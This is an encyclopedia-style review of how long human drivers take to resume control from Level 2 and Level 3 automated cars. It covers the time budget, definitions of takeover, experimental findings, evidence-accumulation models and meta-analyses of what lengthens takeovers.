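# Human takeover time in automated driving and supervisory control

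## Takeover time, time budget and the supervisor's role

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control from a machine that has been operating on its own. Most of the research concerns cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads but need the person in the driver's seat to take over in situations the car cannot handle. This technology has moved from prototypes to commercial products such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From Drivers*). Volkswagen has started testing its own version in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Engineers need to know how long the driver will take because this limits how fast the car may go and determines how far ahead its sensors must reach.

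### One takeover, second by second

A car is driving itself at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway while the person behind the wheel does a visual search task on a tablet. The vehicle in front suddenly swerves into the middle lane, revealing an accident that blocks the lane ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounds and an icon lights up on the instrument panel.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in this position in a driving simulator. Half of them did the task on a tablet and the others on a screen in the centre console. The experimenters had told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it alerted them. This alert, called a takeover request, signals that the human must resume control. Half of the drivers received it 5 seconds before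 the car would have hit the crashed vehicles, and the rest received it 7 seconds before.

At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second, so the drivers had 167 or 233 metres. The table below shows where each event of the takeover falls on that stretch of road. The braking and steering times come from Gold and colleagues. The first-glance and hands-on times come from *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* (Gold and Bengler, 2014), which revisited the same experiment. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) gives these times as figures.

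| Event | 5 s of warning | 7 s of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 0 s, 0 m | 0 s, 0 m |
| First glance at the road | 0.7 s, 23 m | 0.9 s, 30 m |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 s, 50 m | 1.8 s, 60 m |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s, 69 m | 3.10 s, 103 m |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s, 76 m | 3.65 s, 122 m |
| System limit (the crashed vehicles) | 5 s, 167 m | 7 s, 233 m |

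The times are group means, and the distances assume that the car keeps a constant speed until each event. Not every driver both braked and steered. The groups were also small and young. After exclusions, 15 drivers had the shorter warning and 13 the longer one, and the original 32 drivers had an average age under 28. The table is more useful for showing the order and rough spacing of events than for predicting how a 60-year-old would respond on a real road.

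It leaves out the end of the manoeuvre. The driver has to finish changing lane or come to a stop within the 233 metres. A stop may come well after the seventh second, because the car is slowing down. The end is hard to identify even in a full recording. ISO (2018), the international standards organisation, notes in a technical report on driver performance that the intervention passes gradually into a phase in which the driver is still steadying the car.

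The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the moment when the system can no longer cope or a collision would occur. It splits into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + time left to act

Drivers who braked after being warned 7 seconds ahead took 3.1 seconds to react, which left 3.9 seconds. Those warned 5 seconds ahead took 2.1 seconds, which left 2.9. Gold and colleagues call the time left the "remaining action time". At 120 km/h, a car covers about 130 and 98 metres in those times, and to stop within those distances it has to brake steadily at about 4.3 and 5.7 m/s². Both are possible on a dry road, but neither is gentle. The two extra seconds of warning added only about one second of remaining action time, because drivers reacted about one second later.

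A car can extend the time budget after the alert by slowing down while it waits for the driver. In one condition of a simulator study by Zeeb and colleagues, the car was following another at 120 km/h with a gap of 3.5 seconds, and the leading vehicle pulled out 50 metres before a broken-down car. That left about 167 metres, or 5.0 seconds at constant speed. The automation began to brake at 2.5 m/s² as it issued the takeover request, which extended the budget to 6.6 seconds.

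Authors also differ over where the budget ends. Gold and colleagues measure it to the collision. Mostafavi and colleagues measure it to the moment when the driver must intervene to keep the car safe, which comes earlier. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² at most needs 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A budget of 7 seconds to the collision therefore leaves 4.9 seconds until the last moment when braking can prevent it. Comparing budgets across studies requires checking which endpoint each study uses.

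### Who has to watch the road

These cars are usually classified by level, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International, an engineers' association, drew up the scale. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines each level by the roles that the human and the system play in driving. Two of the levels matter for takeover research, and they differ in who must watch the road.

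At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarizes this in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and watches the road itself. The driver may do other things, such as reading or watching a film, but must respond to a takeover request. The drivers in the BMW simulator were in a Level 3 car, which Gold and colleagues call "highly automated", after an older German scheme. On the SAE scale, "high automation" means Level 4, at which the car does not need a human as a fallback.

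In this scheme, a role is what a person is supposed to do, whether or not they do it. The standard gives the example of someone who uses adaptive cruise control (Level 1) without watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. The level therefore determines who should be watching, but whether they are has to be measured. At Level 2, most of the problem is whether the driver is actually watching.

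Level 2 and Level 3 systems also behave differently after a takeover request. A Level 2 system may switch off as soon as it has issued the request, according to the second part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020). A Level 3 system keeps driving for a while and, if the driver does not respond, may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The first part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020) ties this difference to how early the car can detect its own limits. It can detect a motorway exit long in advance. Roadworks that it cannot handle leave the driver some time to take over, and ISO treats this kind of limit as the typical Level 3 case. When the limit arises from the range of the sensors, the driver must take over at once, which is the typical Level 2 case. A Level 2 driver may therefore have no time budget after the alert, and is supposed to compensate by watching constantly.

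### What counts as taking over

ISO 21959, the series to which these reports belong, defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two interpretations of when manual driving starts. One is when the driver is physically ready, for example by putting both hands back on the wheel or pressing a button that activates manual driving. The other is when the driver makes the first conscious input by deliberately steering, braking or accelerating.

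In the experiment with 7 seconds of warning, takeover time is 1.8 seconds on the first reading and more than 3 on the second. The choice of reading can also change a study's conclusion. Zeeb and colleagues sorted 89 drivers by how they divided their gaze between the road and another task. Those who had neglected the road most reacted late and more often wrongly, yet they were physically ready to intervene as quickly as everyone else. A researcher who had timed only the drivers' hands would have found no difference between the groups. This is a good reason to prefer, as Liang and colleagues do, the second reading, which counts takeover time up to the first deliberate control input.

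Identifying a "deliberate" input requires a threshold. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved more than 10 percent of its travel. They took anything smaller as an effort to keep the car steady. Other researchers have adopted these values, but they are a convention. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, use 5 percent for the pedal, following an SAE recommendation. The threshold also depends on the situation. Gold and Bengler point out that when the driver only has to hold the car in its lane, small corrections are the response, so a rule that discards them will miss the takeover.

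The same button press can also end takeover time in one study but not in another. BSI (2023), the British standards body, ends takeover time at a "significant intentional intervention", which can include using a switch to turn the automation off. Liang and colleagues classify a button press under physical readiness.

Takeover time also needs a clearly defined starting point. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, measured it from the takeover request or, if there was none, from the critical event. They excluded studies in which the two came at different moments. In one of these, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the alert, so the drivers could have been responding to either.

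In older papers, "takeover time" may mean either how long drivers took to take over or how much warning they had, which researchers now call the time budget. The abstract by Gold and colleagues refers to "two take-over times", meaning the 5 and 7 seconds of warning. Zeeb and colleagues use the term in both senses within a single paragraph.

### Three delays that are easy to confuse

The time a human needs to take over may mean the time to touch the controls, the time to reach a sound decision, or the time to notice an unannounced failure.

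The time to touch the controls is the shortest takeover time and the easiest to measure. The drivers in the simulator took 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. This time depends mostly on where their hands and feet were and what they were holding, and it is a poor measure of what they had understood.

Researchers use the driver's first deliberate input as a stand-in for the time to a sound decision, which no sensor records. Gold and Bengler warn that a driver who steers or brakes has not necessarily judged the situation correctly. The 2013 experiment supports this warning. Only a minority of the drivers in either group looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, but Gold and colleagues write that both groups could have had accidents if there had been a car in the blind spot. They also interpret much of the braking as a way to gain time for deciding.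 If they are right, the first input can come before the decision, and takeover time understates how long a good decision takes. Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when the driver has regained situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what it will do next. They found that few studies include the time needed to regain situation awareness.

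A silent failure is a failure or limit of the automation that no alert announces, so the response time starts at the failure itself. ISO's example is a Level 2 car in a construction zone that follows lane markings which are no longer valid. The driver must notice that the car is going the wrong way before they can glance at the road, move their hands to the wheel and decide what to do. This first stage has no upper limit, because an inattentive driver may never notice the error, though one who is watching closely may catch it at once. At 120 km/h, the car travels 33 metres for every second the error goes unnoticed. Takeover times from experiments with an alert leave this stage out, so they cannot serve as estimates for silent failures. In principle, the problem is limited to Level 2, because ISO describes Level 3 systems as recognising all of their own limits, but that is a design requirement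 and a real car may fall short of it.

### The driver as supervisor

In supervisory control, a human sets goals for a machine, monitors it and occasionally overrides it, while the machine closes the control loop itself by measuring the effects of its actions and correcting them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to develop the idea. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver chooses a speed and a following distance, and the car measures the gap and adjusts the throttle and brakes.

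A Level 2 driver is a full supervisor. A Level 3 driver still sets the goals and can still override the automation, but stops monitoring until an alert calls for it. This makes the job more pleasant, but the driver starts a takeover with less awareness of the situation and may not know which lane the car is in.

Gold and Bengler cite two older warnings about such arrangements. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the human's part in a system becomes more important as its automation advances, and in 1990 the psychologist James Reason concluded that human cognition is poorly suited to supervisory control. Both were writing more about industrial plants and aircraft than about cars. Gold and Bengler doubt that results from aviation apply to driving, where users are more varied, surroundings more crowded and time shorter. For the same reasons, one should be careful when applying numbers from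 cars to cockpits and control rooms.

The problem has the same structure wherever a machine waits for a human decision before acting, because the human's delay becomes part of the machine's response time. Whether the wait is acceptable depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime.

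## From the alert to the first control action

A driver who is reading when a takeover request sounds has to notice it, leave the text, look at the road, bring their hands and feet back to the controls, choose a response and begin it. If these steps ran one after another, takeover time would be their sum. In practice they overlap, and Zeeb and colleagues proposed a model of how. The alert sets off two chains of events. In one, the hands go to the wheel and the feet to the pedals, until the driver is physically ready to intervene. In the other, the eyes move to the road, and from the first look onwards the driver works out what is happening and selects an action. The driver can respond properly once both chains are complete, so roughly:

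takeover time ≈ whichever is longer: getting hands and feet ready, or looking up, understanding and choosing

The chains can run in parallel because moving a hand and interpreting a scene make different demands on the driver. Interpreting the scene usually takes longer, but McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, give the example of a driver who is eating and decides on an evasive action before finding somewhere to put the food. Their version of the model also includes what happens after the first input, when the driver repeatedly acts, checks the effect and corrects it.

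### The nearly reflexive part

In the 2015 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers first looked at the road 0.69 seconds after the alert on average, and touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. The 20 least attentive drivers touched the wheel as quickly as the others and were not reliably slower to look up, even though they had spent only about 1 percent of the minute before the alert looking at the road ahead. Their longest spell without a glance at the road in that minute averaged 44 seconds. For the 33 most attentive drivers, the figures were 13 percent and 9 seconds. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that the first movements are mostly reflexive.

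The time a driver takes to notice the alert is harder to measure separately, but it seems to depend on what the driver expects. Ruscio, Ciceri and Biassoni (2015) split drivers' reactions to a warning into perceiving it, thinking about it and moving. Expecting the event affected the first two stages but not the foot movement.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they are holding something. In 2017 Zeeb and colleagues tested 95 drivers, most of whom were reading or proofreading on a tablet that was either mounted or handheld. When the situation required steering, drivers holding the tablet took 2.2 seconds to touch the wheel, against 1.5 seconds for those with a mounted one. They also looked at the road later (1.3 against 0.95 seconds), which was surprising because holding a tablet should not slow the eyes. The cause was the order in which drivers acted. Looking up is a fairly weak reflex,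 since about a third of drivers with a handheld tablet (12 of 39) put it away first. They looked up after 2.0 seconds and steered after 3.4. The 23 who put it away while taking over looked up after 0.9 seconds and steered after 2.5.

### Choosing what to do

The inattentive drivers' delay in the 2015 experiment arose after they had looked up. They began to brake after 2.31 seconds, against 1.63 for the most attentive group, and crashed in 45 percent of cases, against 15 percent. Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down car ahead. The other collisions were with cars in the left lane, which Zeeb and colleagues had filled with a passing convoy to leave braking as the only way out. Most of the drivers who crashed had therefore moved into an occupied lane, so their error was more in choosing the wrong manoeuvre than in reacting slowly. The crash rates are a poor guide to ordinary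 driving, because the experimenters had designed an emergency that some drivers would fail and had switched off the car's collision-avoidance systems.

Drivers can also take the wheel quickly but steer poorly. In 2016 Zeeb and colleagues had 79 drivers take over in a bend with faded lane markings, where a side wind began to push the car as soon as the automation switched off. Drivers who had been reading the news or watching a video touched the wheel as promptly as drivers who had been given no task. But over the next ten seconds they strayed an average of 28 to 29 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 20 for drivers without a task. Writing an email had no measurable effect, though drivers rated it the most distracting task. With only 11 drivers in the comparison group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

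The kind of action also matters. In the 2017 experiment, drivers reading from a mounted tablet started to steer 0.27 seconds later than drivers without a task, but they braked only 0.08 seconds later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zeeb and colleagues suggest, as Gold and colleagues did, that drivers who are still catching up with the situation brake to gain time. Braking makes sense even before the driver knows which way to go and whether there is room, as steering requires. The first press of the brake is therefore weaker evidence that the driver has finished deciding than the first turn of the wheel is.

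### Five seconds of warning against seven

The BMW experiment is the best-known test of how warning time affects these stages. Gold and colleagues tested drivers in an automated car and a comparison group who drove the same route manually in the same moving-base simulator. The manual drivers heard no alert, and the accident came into view when they were 5 or 7 seconds away from it. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. Peak acceleration combines braking and cornering, so it measures how violent the manoeuvre was.

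| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) | – | – |
| Peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² (3.29) | 5.67 m/s² (3.94) | 2.89 m/s² (1.52) | 1.78 m/s² (0.46) |

Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less warning react faster but worse. The faster reactions are clear from the table, but the evidence that they were worse is weaker. Drivers with 5 seconds of warning braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Their peak accelerations were also higher on average, but the difference between the two automated groups could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The groups contained 15 and 13 company employees,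 so the behaviour of two or three people can determine whether one group appears to have reacted better than the other.

The contrast with manual driving is much larger. Drivers taking over from automation produced two to three times the peak acceleration of the manual drivers. Even the automated group with 7 seconds of warning manoeuvred about twice as hard as the manual group with 5, although it had more time left once it began to act, so a shortage of time cannot fully explain the difference. The manual drivers had been watching the road and knew roughly what was around them, while the others had spent about 14 minutes under automation, with repeated spells of visual search, and had no such knowledge when they began to take over.

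The effect of warning time is hard to interpret because the alert sounded when the accident came into view, so drivers with more warning also saw an obstacle that was further away. They may have reacted later because the scene looked less urgent, and an alert that came before any hazard was visible might not delay reactions.

### Alerts that come before the hazard

Two experiments on a Swedish test track separated the alert from the hazard. The participants were Volvo employees, and a second driver in the back seat imitated the automation. To take control, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

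In *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), 33 drivers followed another car at up to 70 km/h after half an hour of driving. The car ahead pulled aside 3 seconds before a stationary inflatable car in the lane. The takeover request came 9 seconds before the obstacle for 17 drivers and 18 seconds before it for 16. Doubling the warning time made little difference to how quickly drivers got ready. Both groups took 2.7 seconds on average to put a hand on the wheel. They switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds with the later request and 5.0 seconds with the earlier one, a gap compatible with no real difference. The pooled trend that McDonald and colleagues derived from other experiments predicts a gap of 2.4 seconds.

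The earlier request also helped drivers notice the obstacle in advance, because the obstacle was briefly visible from the crest of a hill about 11 seconds away, before the later request sounded. Of the 16 drivers with the early request, 12 said they had noticed it before the car ahead pulled aside, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late request. The early group began to steer 3.2 seconds before reaching the obstacle, the late group 2.5 seconds before, and a third group, who had been steering throughout with adaptive cruise control, 2.8 seconds before. Nobody hit the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues also credit early braking for the early group's advantage, but their own counts of who braked before the car ahead moved suggest the opposite, so the steering times are the better evidence.

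These drivers first glanced at the instrument display, after 0.8 seconds, and looked at the road only after about 3 seconds, much later than the drivers in the simulators. The alert had displayed a message and a countdown there, and the drivers had to find buttons. Where people look first evidently depends on the car's design as well as on reflex.

Averages also obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Three drivers with the early request needed 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two of them fumbled the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With only 9 seconds of warning, all three would probably have responded too late or crashed.

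The other experiment, in Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), *Automation Aftereffects*, gave 17 drivers a milder task, steering through cones that imitated roadworks. The request to take over came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones appeared, and most drivers had their hands on the wheel within 2 seconds. On average, drivers switched off the automation after 2.9 seconds when it had been driving for 4.5 minutes, and after 3.5 seconds when it had been driving for 14 minutes. Much of that increase came from four drivers who released the buttons too soon and had to try again. After automation, drivers began steering around the cones slightly earlier than they had when driving manually, the opposite of the delay in the BMW simulator. However, they had practised steering through the cones beforehand and had always driven the manual lap first.

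Although both experiments timed a button press rather than the first steering or braking input, they suggest that people take about as long to get ready whether the warning is short or long, but wait longer between being ready and acting when it is long. Consistent with this, when nothing forced a quick response in the 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, more than a third of drivers let their 4-second budget run out before they intervened.

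### Why urgent scenes get faster responses

Evidence-accumulation models offer a mechanism for this wait. They treat the start of braking as the moment when a running total of evidence reaches a threshold. For a driver approaching an obstacle, the main evidence is looming, the growth of the obstacle's image as it gets closer. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give the standard equation:

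dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence gathered so far, and v, the drift, is the rate at which evidence from the scene accumulates. Over each short interval dt, D changes by v dt plus random noise, σ dW. The driver responds when D reaches the threshold. Models usually add a fixed time for seeing and moving, which is separate from the decision time.

In traffic, the drift changes as the obstacle approaches. A common measure of looming is the rate at which the obstacle's image grows, divided by the image's size. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at constant speed, this equals 1 divided by the time to collision. Evidence therefore accumulates at 0.25 per second when the obstacle is 4 seconds away, and at 0.5 per second when it is 2 seconds away.

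The braking times from the BMW simulator can serve for a worked run. Ignore the noise and the time it takes to move a foot, and suppose that evidence starts to build when the driver first looks at the road. With 5 seconds of warning, this happens after 0.7 seconds, when the collision is 4.3 seconds away. By the mean braking time of 2.06 seconds, the collision is 2.94 seconds away. The evidence gathered in between is ln(4.3 / 2.94) = 0.38, which can stand as the threshold. With 7 seconds of warning, the driver first looks after 0.9 seconds, with 6.1 seconds to go, and the total climbs more slowly:

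| Time since the alert | Evidence, 5 s of warning | Evidence, 7 s of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 s | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 s | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 s | over the threshold | 0.30 |
| 3.0 s | over the threshold | over the threshold |

The second total reaches 0.38 after 2.83 seconds, and the drivers braked after 3.10 seconds. Two simpler rules predict the braking time less accurately. If drivers always braked 1.36 seconds after looking up, as the 5-second group did, the 7-second group would have braked after 2.26 seconds. If they waited until the looming was as strong as it was when the 5-second group braked, they would have braked after 4.06 seconds. The accumulation rule's prediction falls between these two because weak evidence still counts but takes longer to add up. This is only an illustration, since it rests on two averages from small groups.

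Noise explains why some drivers respond sooner than others in the same scene. If noise has subtracted 0.1 from the total, the driver with 5 seconds of warning brakes 0.28 seconds later and the driver with 7 seconds brakes 0.40 seconds later, because the total rises more slowly with the longer warning and takes longer to make up the loss. Braking times should therefore vary more when warnings are longer. In the BMW experiment, their standard deviation was 0.66 seconds with the longer warning and 0.34 seconds with the shorter.

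The model also accounts for the test-track results. When an alert comes before the hazard is visible, there is no looming yet, so a longer warning doesn't slow the driver by making the looming weaker. The driver gets ready in response to the alert, and the accumulation begins later.

How well such models fit data is less settled. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that applied them to traffic and found several in which accumulation predicted response times better than a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence. In one comparison of braking models, accumulators performed better than looming thresholds but worse than an ordinary statistical regression. An early accumulator model made simulated drivers brake too soon behind stationary vehicles, the situation in the BMW experiment. Another model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it accumulated looming more slowly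 while drivers were looking away from the road. The review is not fully independent, because 23 of the 28 publications share an author with it.

Those publications concern people driving manually or crossing the road on foot, and Bontje and colleagues deliberately left takeovers out. The case for extending the models to takeovers rests on McDonald and colleagues' finding that drivers respond to them much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, but later. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) provides more direct evidence from everyday driving with assistance systems. Drivers were more likely to take over when the approach to the vehicle ahead produced more looming than their usual braking would have allowed. However, the looming measure only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, and a flexible model of recent speeds and distances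 captured much of the same information.

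## How widely takeover times vary and what lengthens them

Average takeover times differ by a factor of almost 30 across experiments. Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants and extracted 520 averages, one for each experimental condition. These range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The shortest and longest takeover times come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest conditions, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, and drivers took 19.8 seconds to take over.

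The average takeover times from the 520 experimental conditions have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This figure leaves out the variation among drivers within each condition, which can be much larger. With the 60-second countdown, for example, the standard deviation among drivers was 9.3 seconds. An engineer who wants to know how long to wait for a slow driver needs the spread among drivers, which Zhang and colleagues could find for only 397 of the 520 conditions.

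### What lengthens a takeover

The best evidence on why takeover times vary comes from comparisons within a single study, where the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences they found in such comparisons, weighting small and large studies equally.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
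| Longer time budget against a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed against alert with no task | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Traffic against no traffic | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Visual task with hands free against no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |
| Takeover request against none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
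| Second takeover against the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |

Only the effects from six or more studies are statistically significant, because the test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with fewer.

Holding a device delays a takeover far more than looking at one. Zhang and co-authors found that drivers take longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and understand the alert, especially when their arms have far to move. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers use only mounted devices if takeovers can be urgent.

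The figure for sound and vibration is less certain. In Yoon and colleagues' urgent scenario, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to take over after a purely visual request and 2.32 seconds after a sound, according to a table compiled by Liang and colleagues. The benefit of sound probably depends on how easily drivers can miss the visual signal. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 40 drivers in a simulator both a sound and an icon on the central console. Half reported afterwards that they had not seen the icon.

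The 1.19 seconds for closed eyes probably understates the delay after real sleep, since a person can close their eyes and stay awake. Waking brings sleep inertia, which is grogginess and impaired thinking that can last for many minutes. A driver who has just woken may therefore grab the wheel promptly and still be unfit to drive. Zhang and colleagues cite a sleeping driver as an extreme case that their averages cannot capture. Level 3 drivers are supposed to stay awake, but a person with nothing to do on a long motorway journey may doze off.

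Age had no consistent effect on takeover time in the six studies that tested it, although they compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70 years old. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious and getting less absorbed in other tasks. Results varied between experiments. When drivers were reading, Li and colleagues found that older ones took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, while Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups. Favarò and colleagues found nothing in response times or steering to justify age limits. In their simulator, 69 percent of takeovers ended with the car drifting out of its lane, and drivers over 55 kept the car steadiest.

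Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within a study because studies differ in many ways at once. For example, a takeover request makes drivers faster within studies, but across studies the average takeover time is longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). Experimenters who use a request are usually simulating a Level 3 car, so they also tend to give drivers a distracting task and more time to respond.

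### Effects that multiply

To separate such overlapping influences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each study its own baseline. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, because most of the averages are short and a few are very long. Consider a Level 3 car that sounds an alert when a collision is 8 seconds away or less, while the driver is busy with a visual task. For this case, the published coefficients give:

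ln T = 0.766 + 0.231 H + 0.182 R + 0.466 L

The mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds when the situation is urgent, the driver is not holding a device, and the driver does not have to allow for other road users.

These effects add on a logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies the takeover time. A handheld device multiplies it by 1.26, other road users by 1.20, and a lack of urgency by 1.59. The device therefore adds 0.56 seconds in an emergency and 0.89 seconds when the takeover is not urgent. With all three factors present, the mean takeover time is 5.2 seconds.

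These coefficients leave much of the variation in takeover times unexplained. By the model's variance estimates, nearly four fifths of the remaining variation is between studies. Even if every study had used the urgent baseline conditions, about a third would still have averages below 1.5 seconds or above 3.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these differences come from factors many papers do not record, such as the driving speed, the intensity of the alert and how tired the drivers were. A manufacturer therefore has to measure its own car's takeover time rather than take it from the model.

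### Ability and motivation

A driver may take 5 seconds to take over because they cannot go faster or because they see no reason to. Zhang and colleagues borrow this distinction between ability and motivation from Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving. They think motivation explains much of the effect of the time budget, since drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. Motivation may also explain why age matters so little.

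The clearest picture of unhurried takeovers comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph on a motorway where nothing went wrong. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked the driver to resume control or hand it back to the car. Drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe, by pressing a button on a touchscreen in the centre console. Each driver did one run while monitoring the car and another while reading a magazine.

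In Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, the median time to resume control was 4.6 seconds for drivers monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for drivers reading a magazine. Individual takeovers took from 2.0 to 25.7 seconds. The longest came from a driver who was supposed to be monitoring the car, so distraction by the magazine cannot explain it. Zhang and colleagues report a range of averages, which is not directly comparable with this range of individual times. Eriksson's times also end when the driver presses a button, not at the first steering or braking input.

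An experiment by Payre and colleagues, which the thesis reviews, shows that takeover time depends on both motivation and ability. Drivers with 30 seconds of warning took an average of 8.7 seconds in one takeover and 6.8 in another. With only 2 seconds of warning, they took 4.3 seconds. They could evidently take over much faster when they had to, but they still needed more than twice the time available.

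A slow takeover may even be a good sign, so judging an interface by takeover time alone can mislead. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, compared a basic interface with one that used sound, vibration and richer visual information. With the richer interface, drivers took longer to take over, but they recognised the request sooner and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles.

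Takeover times from emergencies are therefore a poor guide to routine handovers, such as leaving the motorway, and vice versa. If a car allows only 3 seconds for a routine handover because drivers responded that quickly to a simulated crash, drivers will often still be putting their things away when the time runs out.

### Conflicting results on traffic and urgency

Sekadakis also fitted a regression to 51 studies, and two of its results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. In the regression, each step up in traffic volume shortens the mean takeover time by 0.68 seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that other road users lengthen it. Urgent takeovers take 2.32 seconds longer than others in the regression, but Zhang and colleagues found them much faster. Both analyses found that drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning, by 0.11 seconds for each extra second in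 Sekadakis's model.

The studies may disagree about traffic partly because they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the driver had to take other vehicles into account when choosing what to do. Sekadakis used the volume of traffic on the road, which can be high without getting in the driver's way. Dense traffic might also lead drivers to watch the road more closely before the alert, so they start with a better idea of what is around them.

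Controlled comparisons, however, suggest that heavier traffic delays takeover. Körber and colleagues varied only traffic density for young drivers with no other task, and the average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Older drivers' takeover times also rose by about a second. This is stronger evidence than a regression across studies, where heavy traffic may coincide with some other feature of the experiments.

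The result on urgency is harder to believe. Sekadakis's model includes the time budget, so its urgency term compares urgent and calm situations that give the same amount of warning, and few experiments can have separated urgency from warning time. The model also implies that an alert saves 4.1 seconds, seven times what Zhang and colleagues found within studies. Both figures look like artifacts of differences between the 51 studies. Sekadakis notes that the studies define their terms inconsistently and often omit measures of variability.

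### The slowest drivers

Conditions with a longer average takeover time also tend to have a wider spread. Across the 397 conditions for which Zhang and colleagues had both numbers, the mean and standard deviation correlated at 0.82. This would be expected if delays lengthen takeover times proportionally, because a device that makes every driver 26 percent slower adds the most seconds for the slowest drivers.

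A worked example shows how this affects the number of late takeovers. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The variance of the logarithms is then ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) = 0.223, so their standard deviation is 0.472. Their mean is ln 3 − 0.223 / 2 = 0.987. A takeover time of 7 seconds has a logarithm of 1.946, which is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, so about 2 percent of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. The last column of the table multiplies every driver's time by 1.26, the effect of a handheld device in the model of Zhang and colleagues.

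| | Hands free | Handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |
| Median | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| 95th percentile | 5.8 s | 7.4 s |
| 99th percentile | 8.1 s | 10.1 s |
| Drivers slower than 7 s | 2.1% | 6.2% |

The mean rises by less than a second, but the share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds triples. A normal distribution with the first column's mean and standard deviation would put only 0.4 percent of drivers above 7 seconds, underestimating the share of late takeovers by a factor of five.

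The parameters are illustrative, but their proportions are realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.12 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both, and the ratio is the same in this example.

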